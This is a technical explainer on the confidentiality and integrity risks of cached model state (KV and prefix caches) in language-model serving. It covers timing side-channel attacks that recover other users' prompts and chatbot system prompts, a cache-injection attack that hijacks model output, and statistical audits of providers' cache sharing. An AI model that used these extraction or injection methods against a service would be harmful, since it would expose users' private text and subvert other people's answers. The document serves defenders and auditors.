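# Security risks of saving, sharing and injecting cached model state

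## What cached model state is and how it could be misused

Cached model state consists of the intermediate results that a language model server saves after the model reads a piece of text, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Most commercial services keep some because it saves computation and waiting time. A company's chatbot sends the same long instructions before every question, and a coding assistant resends the whole conversation at each step, so much of the text a server receives is text it has already processed. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov report in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that at the hosting company Cloudflare, the share of input tokens that came from the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80% once its heaviest internal users began to label their sessions. Providers pass part of the saving on to customers. OpenAI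 discounts reused input by up to 95%. Anthropic charges between a tenth and a fortieth of the ordinary rate for reused input, according to its *Prompt caching*.

The saved state is derived from what customers wrote, so anyone who can read it, or even detect that it exists, may learn something about their text, which is a loss of confidentiality. The model also continues from the saved state as if it had just read the text, so a wrong or altered entry can change the answer even though the prompt looks the same, which is a loss of integrity. A defense against one of these risks often does not protect against the other. For example, keeping customers' entries separate does not repair a corrupt entry, and a checksum that detects corruption does not hide the entry's existence.

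### How a model reads a prompt

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most of them, passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced the open-source serving engine vLLM, set out the arithmetic. For the token at position i, the layer multiplies the token's current vector by three matrices of learned weights and obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query with the key of every token up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

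aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ · kₜ / √d), with t running from 1 to i

Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The output for position i is the weighted average of the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Roughly, a token's key determines how much weight later tokens give it, and its value is what it contributes to their outputs.

The KV cache stores the keys and values for all layers and all tokens so far. It doesn't store queries, because the model needs each one only once. According to *What are KV caches really?* (Lockwood, 2026), keys and values are worth storing because they never change after the model computes them and every later token uses them. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token of its answer.

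Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and fills the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, computing keys and values only for the newest token and loading the rest from memory. The user experiences prefill as a pause before the answer begins, called the time to first token, which grows with the length of the prompt.

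Prefix caching keeps this store beyond a single request. In these models, the keys and values at a given position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Two prompts that open with the same 1,000 tokens therefore produce the same state for those tokens, however they continue, and the server can compute it once. The match has to start at the first token because, as Kwon and colleagues note, a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Above the first layer, the token's vector already contains information that attention drew from those earlier tokens. The word "bank" has different keys and values after "river" than after "savings", and a paragraph that two customers quote in the middle of two different letters has a different state in each.

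### How large the state is

A small open model makes a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8-billion-parameter version 32 layers with 8 key/value heads each, a head being one of several attention computations that run side by side. *AQUA* (2025) lists the same layout for Llama-3.1-8B, with 128 numbers per head. In 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes, one token needs

32 layers × 8 heads × 128 values × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

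A prefix of 1,024 tokens, which is also the shortest that OpenAI caches for its recent models, takes 128 MiB. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, much as an operating system divides memory into pages, so this prefix fills 64 blocks of 2 MiB each. English averages 3.94 characters per token with Llama 3's vocabulary, so the prefix is about 4,000 characters long, and its cached state is about 33,000 times as large as the text.

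The figure varies between models. Kwon and colleagues calculate that the older OPT model with 13 billion parameters needs 800 KB per token. Llama 3 needs less, partly because its 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Providers also store the numbers at lower precision. Cloudflare does this with its KV caches (*Smaller, faster, safer*, 2026), and at 8 bits the example would take 64 MiB. Even so, GPU memory is scarce, and the size of the state pushes operators to share it between requests, send it to other machines and move it to disk. Most of the risks come from those arrangements.

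Recurrent and state space models avoid this growth by keeping a fixed-size summary of the tokens processed so far and updating it with each new token. Raschka, who publishes memory calculations for open models, counts layers of this kind, such as Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, as adding 0 bytes per token. A server can cut a KV cache back to its first 512 tokens and keep using it, but it can't do this with a recurrent state, which mixes everything up to the moment of saving into one object. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer, and "cached model state" here covers both kinds of state.

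### The life of a cache entry

Suppose the 1,024 tokens are a company's instructions to its chatbot, and the server runs vLLM. The first request finds nothing stored (a cache miss), so prefill computes all 64 blocks. Decode then adds more entries. vLLM also keeps those blocks once they are full, so the cache holds the model's answers as well as the prompts. The cached values are valid only for the exact setup that produced them. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, list four things that can change the cached state for the same text: an adapter (a small set of extra weights that customizes a base model), the precision of the weights, their version, and the number format of the cache.

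Next the server gives each block a cache key, which it uses to find the block for later requests and which is unrelated to the keys in attention. The cache key is a hash, a short number that a fixed procedure derives from a longer input. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* lists the inputs: the tokens in the block, the hash of the block before it, and extras such as the adapter, a hash of any image, or a cache salt, which limits reuse to requests that carry the same salt. Since each hash depends on the previous one, the cache key of the 64th block depends on all 1,024 tokens.

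If two different texts get the same label, which is called a collision, a request can receive state that belongs to another text. vLLM has used a cryptographic hash by default since version 0.11. It also offers a faster, weaker one, with a warning that collisions could "leak private information in multi-tenant environments", where several customers share the machines. A label can also leave out something that matters. Song and colleagues examined three connectors that link vLLM to stores shared by many machines, and none included the adapter in the label. When state from one adapter reached a request for another, accuracy in their tests fell from 0.94 to 0.64, with no attacker involved and no error message. vLLM says prefix caching "won't change model outputs", which is true only if the label covers everything that affects the state.

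At startup, vLLM reserves a pool of blocks in GPU memory and assigns them to requests as needed. Blocks from different customers lie side by side in the pool, and the server keeps them separate using its own tables of labels and block numbers. A mistake in these tables can give one customer's request another customer's state. Anyone who can read the memory directly bypasses the tables.

When a second request arrives, the server computes the labels of its blocks from the beginning and reuses the longest run it finds in the cache. Only full blocks count, so if two prompts agree for 1,030 tokens, the server reuses 1,024 and recomputes the other six. This reuse, called a cache hit, makes the answer start sooner. If somebody else's request created the entry, the faster start reveals that somebody recently sent the same text, which makes it a timing side channel. Sometimes the attacker does not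 need to measure the delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of cached tokens with each response. OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing" across the users of one application. Neither company shares entries between organizations, so on their own services the risk is mostly among people behind the same customer account.

While both requests run, they read the same physical blocks, and vLLM counts how many requests are using each block so that it doesn't release one too early. Sharing makes a loss of integrity more damaging, because an error in the block that holds a chatbot's instructions can affect every conversation that starts from it, rather than just one answer, for as long as the block stays in the cache.

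Large services also move cached state between machines. Cloudflare runs prefill on one group of servers and sends the KV cache over the network to another group for decode, as Chen and colleagues describe. A shared store lets any machine in the cluster use state that another has computed. For each transfer, the sender and receiver must agree on what will arrive and where it goes. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces one failure to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, another open-source engine. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) reports that 155 answers were affected, all to extremely long prompts.

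When the last request that uses a block ends, vLLM puts the block in a queue of free blocks but keeps its label, so a later request can still hit it. When the server needs room, it evicts the block that has gone unused longest by removing the label. Eviction does not erase the old keys and values, which stay in memory until new ones overwrite them. Serving engines commonly skip the clearing for speed, as KIberblick explains, and the old contents are harmless only if nothing reads the block before it is fully overwritten.

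Some operators write state to disk instead of discarding it. OpenAI may keep encrypted keys and values in storage local to the GPU for up to 24 hours. Microsoft uses such storage when memory is full, also for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds entries only in memory, for at least five minutes or an hour depending on what the customer pays for, and then deletes them "promptly, though not immediately". Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic cannot clear the cache manually. A stored copy can outlast the process that wrote it and sometimes the model version, so the weights may have changed by the time a server loads it. Someone with access to the disk may also have read or altered the file.

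The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes three attacks that reconstruct a user's input from readable keys and values. OpenAI's point that its cache stores keys and values rather than the tokens themselves is therefore little reassurance to a buyer. Stored state deserves the same protection as the prompt it came from, and in OpenAI's arrangement encryption provides that protection.

### Who could misuse it

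How much any of this matters depends on who is trying and what they can reach. Four kinds of party cover most cases.

| Party | Access | What it could learn | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Sends requests; sees its own answers, response times and bills | Whether someone else recently sent a text that it can guess | Nothing by design; other customers' answers if cache keys collide or the server reuses state out of context |
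| Supplier of documents | Writes a web page, file or message that another person's application gives to the model | Little, since it normally never sees the answer | Answers to other prompts, if the server reuses the state of its text there |
| Someone with access to memory or storage | Reads or writes GPU memory, the network link or the disk | The text behind any state it can read | Any state it can write to |
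| The provider | Runs the model and the machines | The prompts, with or without a cache | Any answer |

The ordinary customer is the weakest of these attackers and by far the most numerous. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) gives this attacker a few normal accounts within their rate limits and no knowledge of other traffic. The attacker can test whether a guessed text is in the cache but cannot read out unknown text. Recovering a text piece by piece takes many such tests, and the victim's blocks must stay in the cache throughout. The danger is greatest when there are few possibilities, for instance in a standard letter where only a name or a diagnosis varies. Song and colleagues' attacker used this method to pick the right prompt from a list of candidates, and succeeded 93% of the time when a shared store ignored the victim's cache salt.

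People who supply documents can already try to mislead a model by writing instructions into a page, with or without a cache. Strict prefix caching gives them no extra power, because a correct cache hit returns the same state that a fresh computation would produce. They can gain power when a server reuses a passage's cached state regardless of what text precedes the passage. *HijackKV* (2026) demonstrates an attack on this kind of reuse that takes over the model's output and needs no system-level privileges. The existing defenses it tested did not remove the threat.

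Researchers disagree about how seriously to take an attacker who can read the cache directly. *CachePrune* (2026), which proposes a way to share caches safely, excludes this attacker on the ground that the KV cache remains internal in real multi-tenant systems. That is reasonable for state that never leaves one GPU, but much less convincing once the state crosses a network or sits in a store that many machines can open. The people with access then include administrators, the cloud company that owns the hardware, and any intruder who reaches the store. Other programs on the same machine are a borderline case. *LLMs in Cloud* reports an attack on locally run models that needed no privileged access and recovered text with an average similarity of 98.7% to the real input. The attack used the processor's hardware cache, however, so measures that protect a stored KV cache would not necessarily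 stop it.

Cache settings don't keep a prompt confidential from the provider, which receives it anyway, but caching does affect how long copies exist and in how many places. The buyer also has to trust the provider on integrity, because an ordinary response contains no proof that the state used to produce it came from the prompt and the advertised model. A request may also pass through more than one provider. Sun and Xiao observed relay services that forward many clients' requests under a single account. The company that runs the model then sees those clients as one customer, so its isolation between accounts does not separate them from each other.

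## What response times reveal about a shared cache

An ordinary customer can learn about other people's text mainly by timing answers, since a cache hit replaces computation with a much faster read from memory. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the saving for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a common data-center GPU. Computing one token takes about two operations per parameter, 14 billion in all, and the chip performs up to 312 trillion per second:

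miss: (14 × 10⁹) / (312 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.045 milliseconds (ms) per token

The keys and values of one token take up 524,288 bytes in that model, and the chip reads 1.5 trillion bytes per second:

hit: 524,288 / (1.5 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.00035 ms per token

Caching one token saves very little time, but the saving grows with the number of cached tokens. For a chatbot's 1,024-token instructions, the same arithmetic gives 46 ms for a miss and 0.36 ms for a hit. A miss takes about ten times as long on a model with 70 billion parameters. Real gaps tend to be wider, because the estimate assumes the GPU works at full capacity.

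When an attacker sends a text for the first time, an unusually fast response suggests that another user has already sent it. *From Models to Services* (2026) summarizes an audit of 17 commercial providers, which found that seven made this inference possible in late 2024 by sharing a cache across users.

With strict prefix caching, the attacker's prompt has to match the cached text from the first token. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 300-token prompt. A complete match saved 17.68 ms. When the attacker had the right document but the wrong text in front of it, the difference was only 0.06 ms, too small to distinguish from noise.

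### Testing a guess and recovering an unknown prompt

Response times can help an attacker in two ways. The much easier one is to test a guess, which *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) defines as deciding whether a shared server has already processed a given prefix. Even a yes-or-no answer can be damaging if the text is a confidential contract or a sentence that links a named person to an illness.

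Song, Pang and colleagues measured how reliably response times reveal whether a prompt is cached, using 4,000 cached and 4,000 uncached prompts that differed only in their last token. A single measurement correctly identified 88% of the cached prompts and mistook 10% of the uncached ones for cached. The difference between these rates, called the one-shot advantage, is 0.78, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. With ten measurements per token, the rates improved to 99% and 0.3%.

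False alarms matter because attackers usually have more than one candidate. Suppose a standard letter could contain any of 100 diagnoses. One measurement per candidate would flag about ten wrong diagnoses along with the right one, while ten measurements per candidate would usually flag only the right one. Repeating a measurement takes extra work, though, because the attacker's own request puts the guessed text into the cache. A second try would then produce a hit whether or not anyone else had sent the text, so the attacker has to wait for the server to evict that entry, or cause it to, before measuring again.

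A semantic cache stores finished answers and searches them by similarity of meaning, so an attacker can run the same test without knowing the exact wording. A hit returns in milliseconds, while a miss can take seconds. On GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, Song, Pang and colleagues distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy in one trial and 95.4% after five.

Recovering a prompt the attacker has never seen is harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷² possible 16-token passages, far too many to test. The search is feasible only if the attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next. Then 16 tokens take at most 16 × 32,000 = 512,000 guesses, and if a language model ranks the likely continuations, most tokens take only a few guesses each.

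Whether an attacker can guess cached text one token at a time depends on the serving engine. SGLang matches cached text token by token. vLLM reuses only full blocks, so a guess that is right for 15 of a block's 16 tokens produces the same response time as a completely wrong guess. An attacker therefore needs to know most of each block already to recover text from vLLM.

### The published attacks

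The attacks below require only an ordinary account and a cache that the attacker shares with the victim. Separating customers' caches stops them all, because a hit can no longer come from another customer's text.

Early Bird, an attack by Song, Pang and colleagues, targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The test server was on a local network and ran SGLang on two A100 GPUs. The attacker could use the chatbot and also send requests directly to the model behind it. The victim's 200 system prompts came from a synthetic collection of more than 350,000, and the attacker trained a predictor on the rest, an assumption that favors the attacker. The attack doesn't depend on any scheduling rule.

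The attack achieved a recovery accuracy of 89%, at 111 requests per token. It needed that many because each token took between five and six guesses and each guess took about 20 requests. Even on the 100 prompts where it did best, the attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens per prompt, or roughly the first ten words, so the 89% is not the share of prompts recovered. Its longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. The predictor limited how much the attack could recover, because the attack gave up on a prompt after 80 wrong guesses at one position.

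InputSnatch, which Zheng, Han and colleagues published later in 2024, worked against vLLM and so had to deal with whole blocks. Song, Pang and colleagues point out that it did this by assuming the attacker knows the fixed structure of the victim's prompt. In a medical setting, it extracted 62% of inputs exactly. For legal questions, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates from 43% to 100%, depending on the area of law. Chu, Shen and colleagues found no comparable figure for requests per token. InputSnatch also worked against GPTCache, where it inferred patterns from retrieved documents.

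PromptPeek, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *I Know What You Asked*, uses the order in which answers arrive instead of their exact timing. It depends on a scheduling rule called longest prefix match, which was SGLang's default at the time. When requests are waiting, the server first takes those that share the most tokens with the cache, so a correct guess is processed before the wrong ones. A single matching token is enough. A scheduler that ignores the cache removes this signal, but not the difference in response time that Early Bird measured.

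On one A100 GPU running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, PromptPeek succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker had no background knowledge, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the template around it, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. These success rates include partial recoveries. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from a commercial marketplace, the attack completely recovered only 56 when the attacker had no background knowledge. When the attacker knew the template, it completely recovered the user's entries in 170.

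The average number of requests per token ranged from 18 for templates of simple instructions to 212 for the marketplace prompts when the attacker had no background knowledge. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten requests. A few rare words account for most of the total, such as the first part of "Frankish", which took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. The published counts leave out the supporting requests needed to make the change of order visible, so the attack sends more requests than they show.

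Wu and colleagues measured these request counts and success rates with a single simulated victim. In a separate test they added users, each sending 40 requests every three hours, and the attack became less effective above 200 users because new entries pushed the victim's text out of memory. Two hundred such users send less than one request per second in total. Recovering a role-playing prompt from nothing took 1,502 requests on average. An attacker also limited to 40 requests every three hours would need nearly five days to send that many, and few cache entries survive that long.

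*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also exploited SGLang's longest prefix match, but improved the attacker's guesses. It trained the guessing model on public text from the victim's field, emphasizing specialist terms that an ordinary model finds hard to predict. The attacker needs to know only the subject area. An employee of a hospital with its own model server, for example, could reasonably assume that colleagues' prompts are medical. The method needed up to 12.48 times fewer requests per token than a model of the same size without this training, with the largest reduction coming from the smallest model tested, on financial questions. Even so, the result shows that an operator can't treat the request counts from 2024 and 2025 as a lower limit, for instance when setting a rate limit to block such attacks.

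The most recent attack, SpliceLeak, applies to caches of retrieved documents. Many applications look up documents relevant to a question and insert them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The document usually follows user-specific text, so strict prefix caching can't reuse the document's state. LMCache, an extension for vLLM, can reuse it, but has to recompute some of the state where the private text meets the document. Sun and colleagues found that the amount of recomputation, and so the delay, depends on whether the text just before the document matches the text that preceded it in the victim's prompt. An attacker who knows the document and shares the server can use this to test guesses about the private text.

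In 30 form-filling tasks with five candidates for each blank, SpliceLeak chose correctly every time, using about 21 requests per task. It also recovered ten tokens in each of 50 templates and 15 free-text questions without an error, at 63 requests per token, but in those tests the true token was always one of the 21 candidates. The results show that an attacker can use the delay to pick the right word from a short list, by a margin of about 104 ms, but not that the attacker's list would contain the right word. Sun and colleagues expect free text to need lists of 100 or more. They also claim that the delay reveals the exact length of the private text, although their measurement is accurate only to within 30 tokens. Making the engine redo the same amount of work for every guess removed the timing difference.

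vLLM's maintainers have acknowledged the channel themselves. Their advisory of May 2025 has the number CVE-2025-46570 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reproduces its description of an attacker on the same backend who guesses at a sensitive prompt or a valuable system prompt. The maintainers' tests, which OSV (2025) lists, gave an AUC of 0.99 for a matching prefix of 8 tokens, presumably with blocks smaller than the default. The AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen miss takes longer than a randomly chosen hit, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

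Despite that result, OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at only 2.6 out of 10, because the attack is complex, requires an account and exposes limited information. That score is for a typical installation and may be too low for a clinic or a law firm, where one confirmed guess can do harm.

The advisory lists versions before 0.9.0 as affected, but upgrading alone does not close the channel. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, still measured it in version 0.28.0. The operator also has to keep tenants from sharing cache entries, for example with a cache salt.

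### How other traffic weakens the signal

The success rates above come mostly from servers that were quiet or had light, simulated traffic. Abu Bakar tested how well the signal survives on a live vLLM server with real users active throughout. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia GB10, the chip in a small desktop machine. The study covered only the easier task of deciding whether a known text is cached. It compared response times before and after a test text entered the cache.

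The main measure is the effect size, the gap between the average response times for cache misses and hits divided by the spread of the times. With only the real users present, the effect size was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two programs began competing for the server with a steady stream of additional requests. It was 0.14 with four programs and 0.08 with eight, but these further drops were too small to distinguish from chance.

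A later experiment of 120 runs varied the share of the attacker's measuring time that overlapped with added requests. The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the study's success rates, assuming that repeated comparisons are independent.

| Overlap with added requests | AUROC | One comparison correct | Majority of nine correct | Comparisons needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
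| None | 0.650 | 70% | 90% | about 30 |
| 18% | 0.586 | 64% | 81% | about 65 |
| 39% | 0.564 | 58% | 68% | about 240 |
| 61% | 0.531 | 53% | 56% | about 2,200 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.574 | 58% | 70% | about 190 |

The signal was weakest at medium load and recovered somewhat when the server was always busy. Abu Bakar suggests that bursts are the reason, because a steady load slows hits and misses alike, while a bursty load may slow only one side of a comparison. The data fit this explanation, since variation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted the loss of signal better than the average number did, but Abu Bakar couldn't observe the scheduler to confirm it. The results kept the same order when the three most informative load levels were alternated, so the time of day is an unlikely cause.

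On a larger vLLM installation with two GPUs, the effect size fell from 3.42 to 0.51 under load. Two trials with SGLang showed no clear change, but neither had a quiet condition for comparison because SGLang shared its hardware with the production server.

These results most clearly weaken the figures for vLLM. An AUC of 0.99 is weak evidence about a server on which the same kind of measurement gives between 0.53 and 0.65. The consequences for the other attacks are less certain. Early Bird measured delays on SGLang, where the new evidence is inconclusive. PromptPeek and OptiLeak rely on the order of answers, which Abu Bakar did not examine, though Wu and colleagues' own test with added users already shows a limit to that method. SpliceLeak relies on much larger delays than a single matching token produces, but each simulated client in its test sent only one request about every four minutes.

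Noise makes recovering a prompt harder than testing a guess, because errors accumulate from token to token. Suppose each token required only one decision, made by a majority of nine comparisons. At the rates in the table, the chance of ten correct decisions in a row is about 33% with no added traffic and 0.3% at the worst load. A real attack would also have to reject several wrong candidates per token and finish before the server evicts the victim's text. On this evidence, an attacker looks unlikely to recover long text exactly from a busy vLLM server, but could still realistically confirm a single well-chosen guess.

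An operator can't count on heavy traffic for protection, as Abu Bakar also stresses, because traffic drops at night and an attacker can wait until then. The study's majority vote is a crude method that uses only which of two answers came first, not by how much. A better statistical method would need fewer attempts. The exact numbers come from one type of chip and one model family, so to learn the risk on a particular service, an operator has to measure it there, at both quiet and busy hours.

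### Which texts are most exposed

An attacker needs access to the shared cache and the exact text before the part they want to learn, including spaces and punctuation. They also need a list of possible continuations that is short enough to test. Some kinds of text meet these conditions much more easily than others.

Forms and standard letters are the worst case, because everyone who uses the same application knows the fixed part. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, PromptPeek used 60 requests to recover the gender, age, weight and height entered in a fitness advice template. Even partial recovery can be serious, as when PromptPeek recovered only the first entries in a long budgeting template, but these included the user's monthly income and regular expenses.

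System prompts are exposed because anyone who uses the chatbot causes the server to load its system prompt into the cache. An attacker therefore doesn't need to wait for a victim or hurry before eviction. System prompts also use conventional wording. When the attacker already knew the user's input, PromptPeek recovered role-playing and simple instruction templates with about 20 requests per token, partly because connecting words such as "how" and "the" are easy to predict. Unusual formatting raised the number sharply, to 2,145 requests per token for one marketplace template with its own section labels and line breaks.

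An attacker often has the full text of a shared document, such as a contract, course materials or a company's internal guidelines, and wants to know whether a colleague or competitor has been working with it. Finding out takes a single test when the text is long, because long texts produce the largest delay. The signal can be less clear in a cache of retrieved documents, because loading the stored pieces also takes time. Sun and colleagues measured averages of 7.7 seconds for a hit and 8.1 seconds for a miss with prompts of 16,000 tokens, a difference that took repeated measurements to detect.

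Free text in a person's own words is the least exposed. PromptPeek sent 1,200 requests to recover a prompt that ended in a Turkish sentence and didn't find the sentence's first token. Under strict prefix caching, a personal detail near the start of a prompt also protects the text after it, because an attacker who can't guess the detail can't go on to guess the rest. That protection disappears when the server reuses documents regardless of the text before them, and it is weak when the detail is easy to guess, such as a coworker's name.

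## Finding out whether a provider shares its cache between customers

The timing attacks work only on a cache that customers share. A buyer can't look inside a provider's cache, but can test for sharing by sending a text from one account and checking whether a second account then gets a faster answer to the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* and ran it on 17 providers in September and early October 2024.

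### How the audit works

The test's null hypothesis is that the provider does not share its cache between users. Under this hypothesis, when one user sends a prompt, the provider stores nothing about it that affects the time to first token of any later prompt from a second user.

To test this, Gu and colleagues collected two sets of 250 response times. The first set came from new random prompts, which no cache could contain. For the second set, one user sent a random prompt one or more times, and another user then sent a prompt with the same beginning. The second set should contain faster responses if the provider shares its cache between the two users. Otherwise, both sets consist of cache misses and should have similar response times.

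Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, or about 5,000 tokens. Random letters work better than ordinary text, which another customer might already have sent. The chance that two such prompts agree on their first 15 letters is below 10⁻²⁵. The auditors limited each answer to one token, so that the total response time was the time to first token. They collected the two kinds of measurement in random order, so that a slow spell at the provider would affect both sets.

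They compared the sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time t, let F(t) be the share of responses in a set that arrived within t. The test looks for the largest lead of the attempted hits over the misses:

D = maxₜ [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

The test uses D to calculate a p-value, the probability of a D at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. It doesn't assume that response times follow any particular distribution. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the p-value was below 10⁻⁸. With n measurements in each set, the p-value is roughly exp(−nD²), so with 250 measurements in each set, D has to reach about 0.27. This means that, for some cutoff time, the percentage of attempted hits faster than the cutoff must be about 27 points higher than the percentage of misses.

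Four stages separate the levels of sharing:

| Stage | Who sends the two prompts | Matching text | What a detection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same user | All of it | The provider caches repeated prompts |
| 2 | The same user | First 95% | It reuses a shared beginning |
| 3 | Two users in one organization | First 95% | Members of an organization share a cache |
| 4 | Users in different organizations | First 95% | All customers share a cache |

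The auditors tested a model at the next stage only after a detection at the previous one, and skipped stage 3 for providers where they had no organization accounts. From stage 2 onward, they tried one preparatory request from the first user per measurement, then five, then 25, and stopped at the first detection. Making three attempts raises the chance of a false detection, so they divided the significance threshold by three. They also halved it where they could use both their own clock and server-reported times. A test with 25 preparatory requests per measurement used about 34 million input tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models, which almost any business customer could afford.

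### Why the threshold has to be strict

Many studies accept a p-value below 5%. At that level, a provider that shares nothing still has a 5% chance of failing the test. Across twenty independent tests of such providers, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Gu and colleagues tested 22 models in the first stage alone, so the usual significance level could easily have led them to conclude wrongly that a provider shared its cache between customers. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the chance of a false positive in twenty tests is about one in five million.

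A later audit, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between November 12 and December 8, 2025. Between two separate Groq accounts, requests meant to hit the cache took 0.29 seconds on average and misses took 0.43, with a p-value of 0.0083. An auditor using a 5% or even 1% significance threshold would have concluded that Groq shared its cache between the accounts. Groq's own counts of cached tokens showed no such reuse, and Fahey, who also used a threshold of 10⁻⁸, correctly reported no detection.

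A strict threshold makes a false positive from chance unlikely, but it doesn't correct a flawed comparison. For example, if a server speeds up after any burst of requests, the second set will be faster whatever the prompts contain, and taking more measurements will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### What the audit found in 2024

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache across all users: Microsoft's Azure, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The model was text-embedding-3-small at OpenAI and Azure, and a small Llama at the other five. Text-embedding-3-small is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that software can use for search.

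OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared its cache only within an organization, as both companies' documentation said. The finding about OpenAI therefore concerns one product, and a buyer who uses several models from a provider can't assume that a test of one covers the rest.

The auditors also measured how well response times separated attempted hits from misses. In this test, average precision would be about 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Most results were near 0.8, with a low of 0.70 at Lepton and a high of 1.00 at Replicate. That is good enough to test a guess about a long text, but Gu and colleagues couldn't recover unknown prompts because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token.

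The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out in February 2025. Fireworks probably made a real change too, since Fahey found no sharing between accounts there a year later.

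Gu and colleagues also concluded from the audit that OpenAI's embedding model, if it is a transformer, is decoder-only, like chat models. OpenAI had not published this. The model produced cache hits for prompts that shared a beginning but had different endings. Prefix caching can't work in an encoder, a common design for embedding models, because each token's state depends on the whole text, so a different ending changes the state from the first token onward. The embeddings changed with the ending, so the server was not simply returning a stored answer.

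Even when the auditors sent exactly the same prompt, the faster responses, which were cache hits, contained embeddings that differed slightly from freshly computed ones, by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in each number. They suspect that OpenAI stored the cached state at lower precision.

### Why a negative result is weaker than a positive one

When the test finds no sharing, the provider may keep its customers' caches separate, or the test may have missed the sharing. The strict threshold makes a miss more likely, especially when only a small fraction of attempts hit the cache. Fahey found such a case when sending requests to OpenAI through OpenRouter, a relay whose customers share its provider account. OpenAI's token counts showed reuse between two OpenRouter accounts in 4.8% of attempts, but the response times showed no significant difference (p = 0.61).

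A timing test would have needed a larger sample to detect the sharing. If 4.8% of attempts are hits, the expected lead D is at most about 0.048, even if every hit is much faster than every miss. Setting exp(−nD²) equal to 10⁻⁸ gives n ≈ 8,000 measurements per set, but both audits used 250. The token counts are convincing despite the low hit rate, because thousands of random letters don't match by accident.

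Routing is a common reason for such low rates. Large providers run many copies of a model, and each copy may have its own cache. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026) explain in *Architecting secure prompt caching* that at their company, Tinfoil, a request benefits from an earlier one only if both reach the same copy. OpenAI likewise keeps cached state on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests per minute can go to other machines.

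In the 2024 test of OpenAI's embedding model across organizations, the result depended on how many requests the first user sent. The p-value was 0.41 after one request, 0.20 after five and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ after 25, so an auditor who stopped at five would have missed the sharing. In one series that Gu and colleagues published, the same user sent the same prompt 25 times in a row. The first clearly fast response was the tenth, and only six were fast.

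The server may also evict an entry before the second user's request arrives, so a test may give different results at quiet and busy hours. Some caches produce no visible difference in response time. In 2024, DeepSeek's token counts confirmed that the auditors were getting cache hits, but their test of response times found no significant difference (p = 0.75). NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* lists several things that can hide a hit, including network delays, calls to outside tools, and batching, in which a server holds a request until it can process several together.

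Token counts avoid most of this noise, but an auditor needs response times as well. In Fahey's direct tests, OpenAI's caching within one account showed up only in the token counts, and Fireworks' only in the response times.

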